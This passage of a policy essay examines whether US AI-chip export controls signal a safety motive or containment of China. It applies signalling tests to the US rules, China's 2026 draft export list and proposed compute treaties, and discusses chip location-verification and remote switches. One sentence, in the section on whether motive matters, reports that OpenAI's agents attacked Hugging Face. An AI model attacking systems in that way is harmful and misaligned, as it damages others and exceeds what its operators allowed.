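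Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* found in two surveys that Russians reacted more strongly to the annexation of Crimea, which prompted the sanctions, than to the sanctions themselves. The second survey had a nationally representative sample of 1,600 people, according to *Do Economic Sanctions Cause Rally Around Flag*. Information about the sanctions did not rally people around their government, but it lowered support for the countries that imposed them. The reason for these sanctions was something Russia had done, which respondents could judge for themselves, whereas a Chinese citizen cannot check in the same way whether an American official is really afraid of AI.

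It may also matter who applies the pressure. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that support for hardline policies rose in Israel after the European Union decided to label goods from the West Bank. In the paper's experiment, people were likely to support concessions only under a complete boycott by a country they saw as a key ally. Few people in China see the United States that way. Only 17 percent of Chinese respondents regarded it as a friend in a spring 2025 survey, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*. A later survey of 2,506 people, in China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), found public support for retaliating against new American export sanctions even if it hurt China's economy.

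Trust is already so low that giving safety as a reason can do little further damage. Love (2025), in *Why Being Sanctioned Changes How You Think*, argues that even sanctions that do no economic harm provoke the target, because the target sees them as a sign that the sender is an enemy. If he is right, Chinese people draw most of their conclusions about American intentions from the denial of chips, before anyone explains it.

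### What a direct test would need

None of this evidence compares the same restriction with and without a safety reason. CoCom, the engine sanctions and the chip rules had different reasons, but they also came in different years, when the government was doing many other things. Throughout the diplomatic record, the effect of the explanation is hard to separate from the effects of the restriction itself, a trade dispute and the state of China's chip industry. The experiments avoid that problem, but they varied whether a restriction existed, whom it hit or who imposed it, not whether it came with a safety reason. Their questions were also mostly about trade or territory, not about whether an American warning was sincere.

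A direct test would describe one chip rule to four groups of Chinese respondents and change only the explanation. The first group would read that the rule protects the American lead, the second that it prevents an AI catastrophe, and the third that it does both. The fourth would read no explanation. To measure each way of losing trust separately, the researchers would then ask whether Washington would lift the rule if China met its demands, whether China should join an inspection scheme, and what respondents thought of Chinese scientists who favoured one. Such experiments are feasible. *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020) used one in Venezuela to study how a sender's framing affects the response to sanctions, and Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China about rhetoric that accuses China of breaking its trade promises.

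The sample would have to be large, because the effect of an explanation may be small beside that of the denial. Steinberg and Tan's test of whether China was singled out shows the difficulty. A difference of 0.14 points with p = 0.19 implies a standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, of about 0.11. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or

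2.8 × 0.11 ≈ 0.3 points

Groups of that size were more than large enough to detect the effect of the reminder, which moved opinion by 0.7 points. The study would have needed groups four or five times as large, with more than 3,000 people in each, to detect an effect of 0.14 points as reliably. The safety reason could cause an extra loss of trust about that small, and most existing studies would miss it.

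Even a very large survey would measure citizens' views, but a few officials decide whether China accepts an agreement. Pauly could study how leaders judged American assurances because he had access to South Africa's apartheid-era archives and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. China is unlikely to open comparable records on the chip controls for decades.

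## Whether a safety regime can be told apart from containment

Officials in Beijing and Jakarta cannot read Washington's internal records on the chip controls either, so they have to infer its motives from what it does. They can learn little from many of its actions, because governments with very different aims would take them too. A government might deny China chips because it feared an AI catastrophe or because it wanted to hold China back. An action helps distinguish these motives only if a government with one of them would be much more likely to take it than a government with the other.

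Most governments have several motives, so it helps to ask which they would put first if those motives conflicted. A government that puts safety first would give up part of its lead to make a catastrophe less likely, while one that puts containment first would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to hold back its rival.

### Costly signals

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can sink costs, by giving up something now that it cannot get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to be worse off later if it breaks its word. If the American government halted a large training run for three months, it would sink a cost, because it could not recover the lost time. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centres would tie its hands, because the inspectors could expose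 cheating.

Fearon was writing mainly about threats. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argued that a government can also reassure others, by making gestures that a hostile government would find too risky. He explained the end of the Cold War partly this way. Under the 1987 missile treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000. A government that planned to attack western Europe would hardly have done both. But the Soviet Union was also running out of money, and a hostile government that could no longer afford its army might have cut it too.

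A little algebra shows what makes a gesture convincing. Suppose that being trusted is worth b to a government whatever its motive, and that it considers capping its own largest training runs. The cap costs a government with a safety motive s, and one with a containment motive c. The first cost is lower, because a government that fears a catastrophe wants slower training anyway. Only the government with the safety motive will adopt the cap if

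s < b < c

If one kind of government loses 2 by adopting the cap and the other loses 9, and the trust gained is worth 5, only the first will adopt it. If other countries then offered a reward that raised the value to 10, both would adopt the cap, and nobody could tell from it which kind of government had done so. China would therefore learn less from an American limit that it had rewarded generously than from one that Washington adopted unprompted.

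The sales American companies have lost because of the chip controls therefore also reveal little about Washington's motive. Supporters sometimes offer these losses as proof of good faith. The losses do show that Washington is serious, but a government bent on containment would accept them just as willingly.

### How far a signal should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form,

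odds after = odds before × (chance of the act under safety ÷ chance of the act under containment)

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a Chinese official starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the controls are meant for safety rather than containment, a probability of 20 percent.

| What Washington does | Chance under safety | Chance under containment | Ratio | Probability of safety afterwards |
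| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a speech about AI risk | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Accepts an inspected limit on its own training | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Accepts no such limit | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 15% |

The speech barely changes the odds, since a government would probably give it whether its motive was safety or containment. The inspected limit is ten times as likely if the motive is safety, so it raises the odds of safety from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 percent.

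The absence of a limit is much weaker evidence than its presence, because in this example most governments with a safety motive would not accept one either. They might fail to get it through Congress, or think, as Dario Amodei does, that a country needs a secure lead before it can slow down. Suppose instead that 90 percent of such governments would accept an inspected limit, and 9 percent of the others. Governments with a safety motive would still be ten times as likely to accept, but a refusal would now cut the probability of a safety motive from 20 percent to under 3 percent. An excluded state should therefore conclude more from American inaction if it thinks a limit would have been easy to accept.

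Starting beliefs also matter, so two officials could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about Washington's motive. After seeing the inspected limit, an official in Singapore who began at even odds that the motive was safety would be 91 percent confident of it, while one in Beijing who began at 1 percent would reach only 9 percent.

A state can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if each piece adds something new. A limit on training and a published report by the inspectors who check it are largely one piece of evidence, because a government that accepts inspection can expect a report.

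### When the motive may be money

Some observers suspect that Washington mainly wants revenue. Suppose that the official gives safety, containment and commerce weights of 1, 4 and 1, so that the probabilities are about 17, 67 and 17 percent. Washington then sells restricted chips to China for a share of the proceeds, as it did with the H20 and H200. Suppose that a government moved by money would do this with a probability of 80 percent, and either of the others with a probability of 10 percent. The weights become

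1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for safety

4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for containment

1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for commerce

These add up to 1.3, so the probabilities are now about 8, 31 and 62 percent. The sale counts against both safety and containment, but the odds between those two are still 1 to 4.

This example probably underestimates how likely containment is as a motive. A government that wanted to stay ahead might sell older chips and let its companies spend the profits on newer ones, which is roughly how Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the change. If there is a 30 percent chance that such a government would make the sale, containment is again the most likely motive, at 57 percent, and safety falls to about 5 percent. Either way, the sales make people who defend the controls on safety grounds less credible.

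### Seven tests

An outside government can look for features of a rule that would suit one motive and get in the way of another. Seven questions cover most of them:

1. Does the limit bind the supplier and its allies?
2. Does the threshold follow the hazard or the rival's position?
3. Can an excluded state earn access by meeting stated conditions?
4. Can a buyer get access with money or trade concessions?
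5. Does someone other than the supplier check compliance?
6. Do the limits loosen when the hazard falls?
7. Does the supplier deny chip-making as well as chip use?

Whether the limit binds the supplier is the most revealing test, because an uncontrolled AI system would be no safer for having an American owner. The limit has to apply to the supplier's own AI development, which is different from a burden on its companies. An Associated Press report carried by KSL illustrates the difference. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and later lifted the restriction. The request was prompted by concern about what the models could do, and an American company lost customers because of it. But it restricted access by nationality, so Americans could keep using the same models.

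A threshold that follows the hazard stays where it is when a rival catches up, and applies to anyone who crosses it. The rule of November 2026 starts to apply at about 760 H100 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, they would need

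10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or more than ten years. The threshold is therefore far too low to be aimed at the largest training runs. It could still make sense as protection against misuse, since running a dangerous model takes much less computing power than training one. That would not explain why a Chinese drug company falls under it and a Swiss one with the same chips does not.

Stating conditions for access is awkward for a government that wants to contain a rival, because the rival might meet them. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to stating such conditions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a programme under which a foreign company could qualify once and then build data centres in specified places, up to a set size, without further licences. Companies from arms-embargoed states, including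 China, could not apply, however careful they were. The November rule abolished the programme, according to the National Law Review. A Malaysian company can therefore no longer qualify in advance and has to argue each case.

If outsiders check compliance, a supplier can no longer declare a violation whenever it would be convenient. A government motivated by safety loses little by this, unless it fears that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. That fear is reasonable, since stolen model weights could themselves be dangerous. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence against a safety motive than it may seem, but accepting an independent body that checks everyone would be good evidence for one.

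### Tests that separate the motives poorly

A sincere non-proliferation regime might deny other states the means to make chips, even though this looks like an attempt to hold back their industry. Countries that sell nuclear reactors and fuel are reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because a state that has them can make bomb material secretly. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up plans for extracting plutonium, although it was protecting both. Similarly, imported chips would be easier for an AI safety regime to count than chips a state made itself.

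The nuclear comparison suggests a better version of this test. Suppliers that withhold enrichment technology usually offer reactor fuel instead, so a country can generate electricity without gaining the means to make a bomb. A similar chip regime would deny China chipmaking machines but sell it inspected chips. US controls have mostly denied China both. The H200 licences did allow chip sales while the limits on machines stayed in place, but none of their conditions concerned how safely anyone trained a model.

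One test is whether limits loosen as the hazard falls, but this is hard to observe because so far the hazard has mostly grown. A supplier might also release old chips for reasons unrelated to safety. Under the old "sliding scale", for example, limits loosened every few years although the policy's stated aim was to stay ahead. The test would work only if new evidence showed that some use of chips was less dangerous than people had thought while those chips still mattered for competition.

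Sales for money help to identify a commercial motive but, as the example above showed, may not separate safety from containment. Trade concessions are harder to interpret, because a government with any of the three motives might have suspended the Affiliates Rule to get rare earths. A long series of such bargains would be more informative, because it would show that officials are willing to relax the controls in exchange for things unrelated to how anyone uses AI.

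### China's draft limits on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed AI export controls of its own. Its Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订*, 2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, and two days later the firm still described the list as a draft. A registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list appears, anyone exporting a listed technology must register with the Commerce Ministry before proceeding, even if the export has already begun.

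The ministry gave reasons that supporters of AI safety would recognise, and that the American bureau has not given for its chip rules. It wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the Associated Press translation. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry was worried that non-state groups could get hold of AI that writes and alters malicious code, and threaten "the shared security of humanity". But the ministry also cited national security, and the details of the draft matter more than the quoted phrases.

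Some of those details do follow the hazard. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, which can serve defenders as well as attackers. They would also restrict the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

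- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. The Biden administration and California have used the same figure. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached it, and the largest had taken about a fifth as much.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a small part of themselves at a time, so the training figure understates how capable these models are.
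- The model ranks among the world's ten best in public evaluations of such things as overall performance, number of users' requests, training efficiency or safety.

The last threshold depends on China's competitive position. ChinaTalk notes that ranking in the top ten on a single measure might be enough to meet it. A company could then need a licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world, which is hard to explain if the aim is to stop dangerous models from spreading.

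Stranger still, the draft would subject a restricted model installed at one hospital in Brazil to closer review than the same model published for everyone, although nobody can recall weights after publication. IThome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted the ministry's answers to questions about the draft. A company that installed the model on a foreign customer's own servers would be exporting technology and would need a licence. If the company published the model for everyone, it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says would take effect more or less on filing. Technology that is already public falls outside the list. The bans on the most dangerous items would presumably still hold, since nobody can get a licence for a banned export. ChinaTalk's simpler explanation for the leniency is that open models have won Chinese companies users and trust around the world.

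The draft also lets foreigners use restricted models over the internet or in an app. This could serve safety, because a developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse and cut a user off. It could equally serve a company that wants to sell a service without revealing how it works. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* lists restrictions on designs for stacked AI chips and flash memory, and these fit the commercial explanation better.

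Chinese leaders may not see two motives here. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, an opinion piece on the Hong Kong news site HK01, welcomed the draft as China's move from fearing that others would cut off its supplies to having leverage of its own. But the ministry said that the list was routine and aimed at no country.

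Foreign analysts mostly saw the draft as a source of leverage. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors called it "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The newspaper noted that Beijing had added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls as US trade truce* (2026), the former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler said the new tool would let Beijing control how much it exported and to whom. These analysts inferred China's motives from its conduct, much as Chinese officials infer American motives from the American controls.

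### The tests applied

| Test | American controls of October 2022 | American rule of November 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binds the supplier and its allies? | No, it limits sales to China | No limit on training at home; American-run data centres abroad need a licence to serve restricted companies | No, it limits exports and not training in China |
| Threshold follows the hazard? | Partly: chip speed matters, but only for China | Partly: it exempts recommender systems, but depends on the customer's headquarters | Mixed: malicious code and training size, but also world rankings |
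| Access for meeting stated conditions? | Not for Chinese companies; case-by-case review for some foreign-owned chip plants in China | Not for China; better prospects for the five listed countries if they police diversion | Partly: automatic licences in listed situations, and easier terms for members of a new AI organisation |
| Access for money or concessions? | Not in the rule, but later sales of the H20 and H200 | Not in the rule, and too early to judge | Not in the draft, though analysts expect bargaining |
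| Someone else checks? | No | No, the American bureau judges data centres' records | No, the Commerce Ministry decides |
| Loosens when the hazard falls? | No commitment | No commitment | The ministry promises to drop technology that is no longer advanced |
| Denies production as well as use? | Yes, chip-making equipment | Yes, it tightens limits on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers | Yes for chip designs and model technology; use over the internet stays free |

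Neither American rule looks like a safety-based compute regime. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security skipped a form of rulemaking that would have required it to take comments first, because of the urgent need to "counter China's actions". Morrison Foerster, an American law firm that advises on the rules, describes the trend since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for "military and civilian purposes". When the November rule appeared, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for protecting America's leadership in the race for super intelligence, according to VOA.

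An official in Beijing should still not treat the seven bad results as independent evidence, because several of them follow from Washington's decision to sort customers by where they are headquartered. Once it had made that decision, Washington had no reason to bind American developers or to tell Chinese companies how to qualify. The official should count the decision once, as strong evidence that the rules are not mainly about accidents or loss of control.

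The tests are also better at ruling out a safety motive than at proving containment. A government concerned only about the Chinese army would fail most of them too, because it would target China, trust its own laboratories and refuse foreign inspectors. The exemption for recommender systems suggests this military motive, while Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead suggests containment. The US response to a proposal to supply civilian users under inspection would be better evidence, because a government with only the military motive could accept it and one bent on containment would refuse.

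The bureau can fairly object to being tested on whether it limits training in the United States, because Congress gave it power over exports, not over domestic training. An excluded state should therefore judge the American government as a whole. Congress could limit training by American developers, and it has not done so.

China's draft does somewhat better on hazard and on conditions, but it is no closer to a safety regime on the most important test, because the ministries would stop a company from exporting a tool that writes malicious code but not from building one. The promise to drop controls on outdated technology resembles the old American sliding scale, since it depends on how advanced a technology is rather than on whether it is harmless. Easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025, could reward good conduct or merely friendship,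 depending on what the organisation requires of its members.

The draft also combines separate decisions, which may have different motives. China would have reason to ban exports of malicious-code tools even if it had no rivals, but it would have little reason to require licences for memory-chip designs. Applying the tests to each item is therefore fairer than judging the whole list at once. The same is true of American rules that cover both missile laboratories and drug companies.

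### Whether motive matters

One could object that the motives behind chip controls are irrelevant. If the controls lower the risk of a catastrophe, they do so whatever officials hope to gain, just as a speed limit set to collect fines still saves lives. On this view, an excluded state should judge a rule only by its effects. To do otherwise would mean rejecting a good rule because it came from a rival.

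The objection holds for a rule that nobody can change. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions often make no difference to whether an act is permissible, but he made an important exception for cases where they help predict what someone will do next. Chip controls fit this exception, because officials decide on licences every week and have rewritten the rules almost every year. How officials respond to events should show which motive they put first when motives conflict.

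| Event | If safety prevails | If containment prevails | If revenue prevails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers find a reliable way to control large models | Controls ease | Controls stay | Sales follow demand |
| Chinese models catch up and prove safe | Controls stay or ease | Controls tighten | Officials approve sales to keep customers |
| An American model causes a serious accident | Limits tighten at home too | Limits tighten abroad, if at all | Little changes |

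Events in 2026 partly tested the last row. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, some American companies paused part of their work. The next large American chip rule, in November, restricted the computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad but did not restrict training in the United States. An excluded state that had assumed a safety motive would have expected a different rule. But one case cannot settle the matter, especially since officials may have planned the rule long before the attack.

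Such predictions can change what a state should do today. Suppose that China is deciding whether to let inspectors into its data centres. If Washington has a safety motive, the controls will ease in return, and the arrangement is worth 5 to China. If it has a containment motive, it will use what the inspectors learn to write tighter rules, and China loses 3. With p as the probability of a safety motive, China gains on average if

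5p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the earlier example matters. At 20 percent China should refuse, and at 71 percent it should accept, although the inspection scheme is the same in both cases.

Motive is less useful for predicting the distant future, because an administration lasts four years and the next one may want something else. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office, and companies that had studied the Biden administration's intentions learned little about what would replace it. Motives also differ within one government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November rule, so a foreign official who had judged Commerce correctly could still have been surprised.

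An excluded state therefore has reason to care who can change a rule as well as who wrote it. If Washington could lower a threshold only with the agreement of the states it applies to, those states could rely on the threshold without trusting Washington very much. The present controls offer no such protection, since under the November rule the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the licence list without that country's agreement.

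## Compute regimes designed for acceptance by those they restrict

Neither the American chip rules nor China's draft limits what developers may train at home. Three proposals would add such limits and offer chips to states that accept the same rules. They differ in how far the supplier states would have to restrict themselves and in who would verify compliance.

### What each proposal would limit

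*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a proposal from the University of Cambridge, starts from the existing American controls. It would have governments regulate their own developers first. A company planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to tell its government, protect the model from theft and eventually let outsiders test it. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and check that members followed them.

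A Secure Chips Agreement would then do for chips what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for uranium. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Each chip would carry a unique number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry.

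*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states that would make three commitments: to regulate their own AI developers, to share the benefits of AI, and to keep chips and cloud computing from states outside the group. Its title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. The rules would be stricter for models that tests showed to have dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find the developers whose models need testing, and each would deal with harmless models under its own law.

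The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned of human extinction from AI for many years, would go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with the same limits for every party, including the United States and China:

- Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking.
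- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.

MIRI's team would ban training above a set amount of compute. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times that amount. Belfield's oversight would begin at 100 times MIRI's limit.

The draft also requires anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to keep them at a site that inspectors can visit. Those 16 chips have about 253,000 TPP in total, and the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is 47 times higher. Scher and colleagues chose such a small number so that hidden clusters would be useless for large training runs. At half their top speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

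That protection would weaken as methods improved. Developers have needed about three times less computation each year to reach a given level of capability. If that continued for four years, 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken

3^4 × 10^24 = 8.1 × 10^25

at the start, close to the level at which Belfield's oversight begins. MIRI's team would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general models and into more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, which neither of the other proposals requires.

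### Inspections and breaches

Belfield's agency would start by comparing companies' published documents with their promises, later send encrypted queries to chips, and only then visit data centres. Auditors would also check the registry at random and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. A state that broke the rules would stop receiving new chips. Belfield thinks this would hurt within a few years at most, because old chips quickly become uncompetitive.

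In O'Keefe's plan, experts from a central organisation would inspect members. Members would also review one another, as governments do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing both hardware and software.

Under the MIRI draft, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, wherever it took place. Either government could also ask to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours if both governments agreed to the inspection. Each could therefore block inspections on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each use its own satellites and intelligence services, and by giving both everything the treaty's technical staff learn. Another version of the text, *Article VII*, gives the routine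 inspections to an international agency instead.

The penalties in the MIRI draft range from sanctions and the loss of hardware to, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. They could apply to states that never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. Few governments would sign such an agreement without great confidence in the other members.

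### What a restricted state would gain

Belfield proposes offering chips to states that comply. O'Keefe would let poorer members choose among benefits, including cheap access to advanced models, computing power to run them, training for local experts and cash. He wants the recipients to help write these terms from the beginning. He also warns that a state might take the chips and model weights and then leave the regime. Providing computing power from another member's data centre avoids this problem because the host can cut off access, but that also keeps the recipient dependent on the host.

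China would gain the most from the MIRI draft. American companies would stop their largest training runs, Chinese inspectors could confirm that they had, and China would share control of the treaty with the United States. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both governments.

Malaysia would probably prefer O'Keefe's plan. Under the MIRI draft, it would exchange a rule written by the United States for one written by the United States and China. Those two could admit other countries to the governing council, but until they did, they could change the treaty without anyone else's agreement, and Malaysia could only send them recommendations.

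### The seven tests applied to the proposals

| Test | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binds the supplier and its allies? | Yes, their developers face the same standards | Yes, though each government enforces the rules at home | Yes, everyone has the same limits |
| Threshold follows the hazard? | Partly: training size for developers, but speed for chips | Yes, tests of what a model can do | Mostly: training size, the same for all |
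| Access for meeting stated conditions? | Yes in principle, but members keep the final decision | Yes for most states, but China's place is undecided | Yes for chips, less clearly for chip-making machines |
| Access for money or concessions? | Not in the design | Not in the design | Not in the design |
| Someone else checks? | An agency, probably made up of American allies | A central organisation and fellow members | The United States and China check each other and everyone else |
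| Loosens when the hazard falls? | No stated rule | Harmless models stay outside the rules | Suggested conditions, but both powers must agree |
| Denies production as well as use? | Yes, to states outside | Yes, to states outside | Yes, to states outside, and it stops research on better AI chips everywhere |

Unlike the American rules, all three proposals bind the supplier, so adopting one would be good evidence that a supplier government is motivated by safety.

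Two of the proposals still serve the American side of the rivalry. O'Keefe recommends sharing benefits partly because it would give poorer countries an alternative to Chinese aid. Belfield pairs the chips agreement with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build the most advanced AI, with a clear lead over any Chinese project. He also expects his agency to start without China, because China objects to the chip controls and the United States fears espionage. Chinese companies would then need certificates from an agency run by China's rivals to get their chips.

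### How a chip could report where it is

All these schemes need some way to know where chips are. The best-developed method of remote checking measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, and it has to go both ways, so if the answer takes t milliseconds the chip can be no farther away than

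d = 200t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds, not the few microseconds Belfield gives, so the test is easier than he suggests. An owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key into another machine near the server, and it is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

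This gives an American exporter a cheap way to catch smugglers, but it means a Chinese or Malaysian buyer owns a chip that answers messages from abroad and contains a key the buyer cannot read. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless an outside authority keeps sending them approval. Such chips would be useless to a smuggler, but in a dispute a foreign government could use the same feature to switch off an honest owner's data centre.

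The supplier wants a mechanism that the chip's owner cannot alter. Making the chip harder to tamper with helps the supplier, but it can also make the chip harder to examine for the owner, who wants a mechanism that the supplier cannot misuse.

### The H20 dispute

China raised this problem before any American law required such a mechanism. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties then introduced a House version. The bill would have the Commerce Department require location verification in exported AI chips within six months of becoming law. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had also spoken of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

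On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company and told it to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Its announcement gave no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

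Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that nobody should build kill switches into chips, because hackers would find and use them. Nvidia also meant its denial for Washington, where it was resisting the bill.

Beijing had other reasons to oppose the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The summons is therefore weak evidence that officials really believed the chip had a backdoor. But Nvidia could not have proved that it didn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed off-switch that would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. The H100, which belongs to the same family as the H20, has 80 billion, so the switch would take up less than a two-millionth of the chip. Nobody could find it by searching the whole chip, so a search that found nothing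 would be little evidence that no switch was there.

At the end of April 2026, Chatham House said the Chip Security Act was still making its way through Congress. Nvidia had already taken a partial step voluntarily. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia planned to publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines. Because the software is optional, an honest operator in Malaysia could use it to reassure an exporter, but it would not expose smugglers, who would not install it.

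### Making the hardware easier to trust

Several remedies would give the supplier its information while limiting what it could do with the chip. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms, from ones governments could use now to ones that exist only as ideas. The mechanisms most useful for an international treaty were among the least mature.

One remedy is to publish the design. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its software. Engineers have proposed using them in a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that would monitor everything going in and out. Experts in Beijing could study the design before anyone built it, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed it.

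They could do this by choosing chips at random from a shipment and taking them apart. If the supplier had altered every chip, they would need to open only one. If it had altered a fraction f of them, the chance of finding at least one among n chips would be

1 − (1 − f)^n

If one chip in every hundred has been altered, opening 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that a laboratory would recognise the alteration, which is far more realistic for a small security processor than for the whole AI chip.

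Joint inspection needs no new chips. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A seal cannot shut down a data centre, so an owner has less to fear from it than from a remote switch. A seal doesn't prevent cheating, but it shows that someone has cheated. Ansari thinks treaties should aim for this kind of evidence, because no hardware is likely to withstand a determined government forever. But joint inspection brings foreign inspectors near valuable models and sometimes military computers. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks, though other members might then suspect that the most dangerous work was happening there.

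A chip could also disclose only facts that both sides had agreed on, such as that it was within 500 kilometres of a server or had stayed below a training limit, without revealing the data or the model. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters easy for an owner to manipulate, since Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a programme begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues hope to fit secure controls to existing chips sooner, but in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress on the mechanisms needed. Until such controls are ready, they would rely on on-site inspectors.

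Slower cables between chips are a simpler safeguard. Training a large model usually requires much faster links than running one, and both the owner and an inspector can see which cables are installed. But the limit has to be severe, since DeepSeek trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800 despite that chip's slower links.

If a regime included a remote switch, several governments could each hold part of the key. The MIRI draft would allow chips that its governing council could disable, and the council acts only if the United States and China agree. With a divided key, Washington could not switch off Chinese data centres on its own during a trade dispute. Malaysian data centre operators would be less reassured, because two foreign governments could still agree to switch off their facilities.

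Some ordinary tools are ready now. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips, and power meters can reveal a large data centre. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against owners trying to disguise their work, which is the case that matters most between rivals.

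### Whether anyone would join

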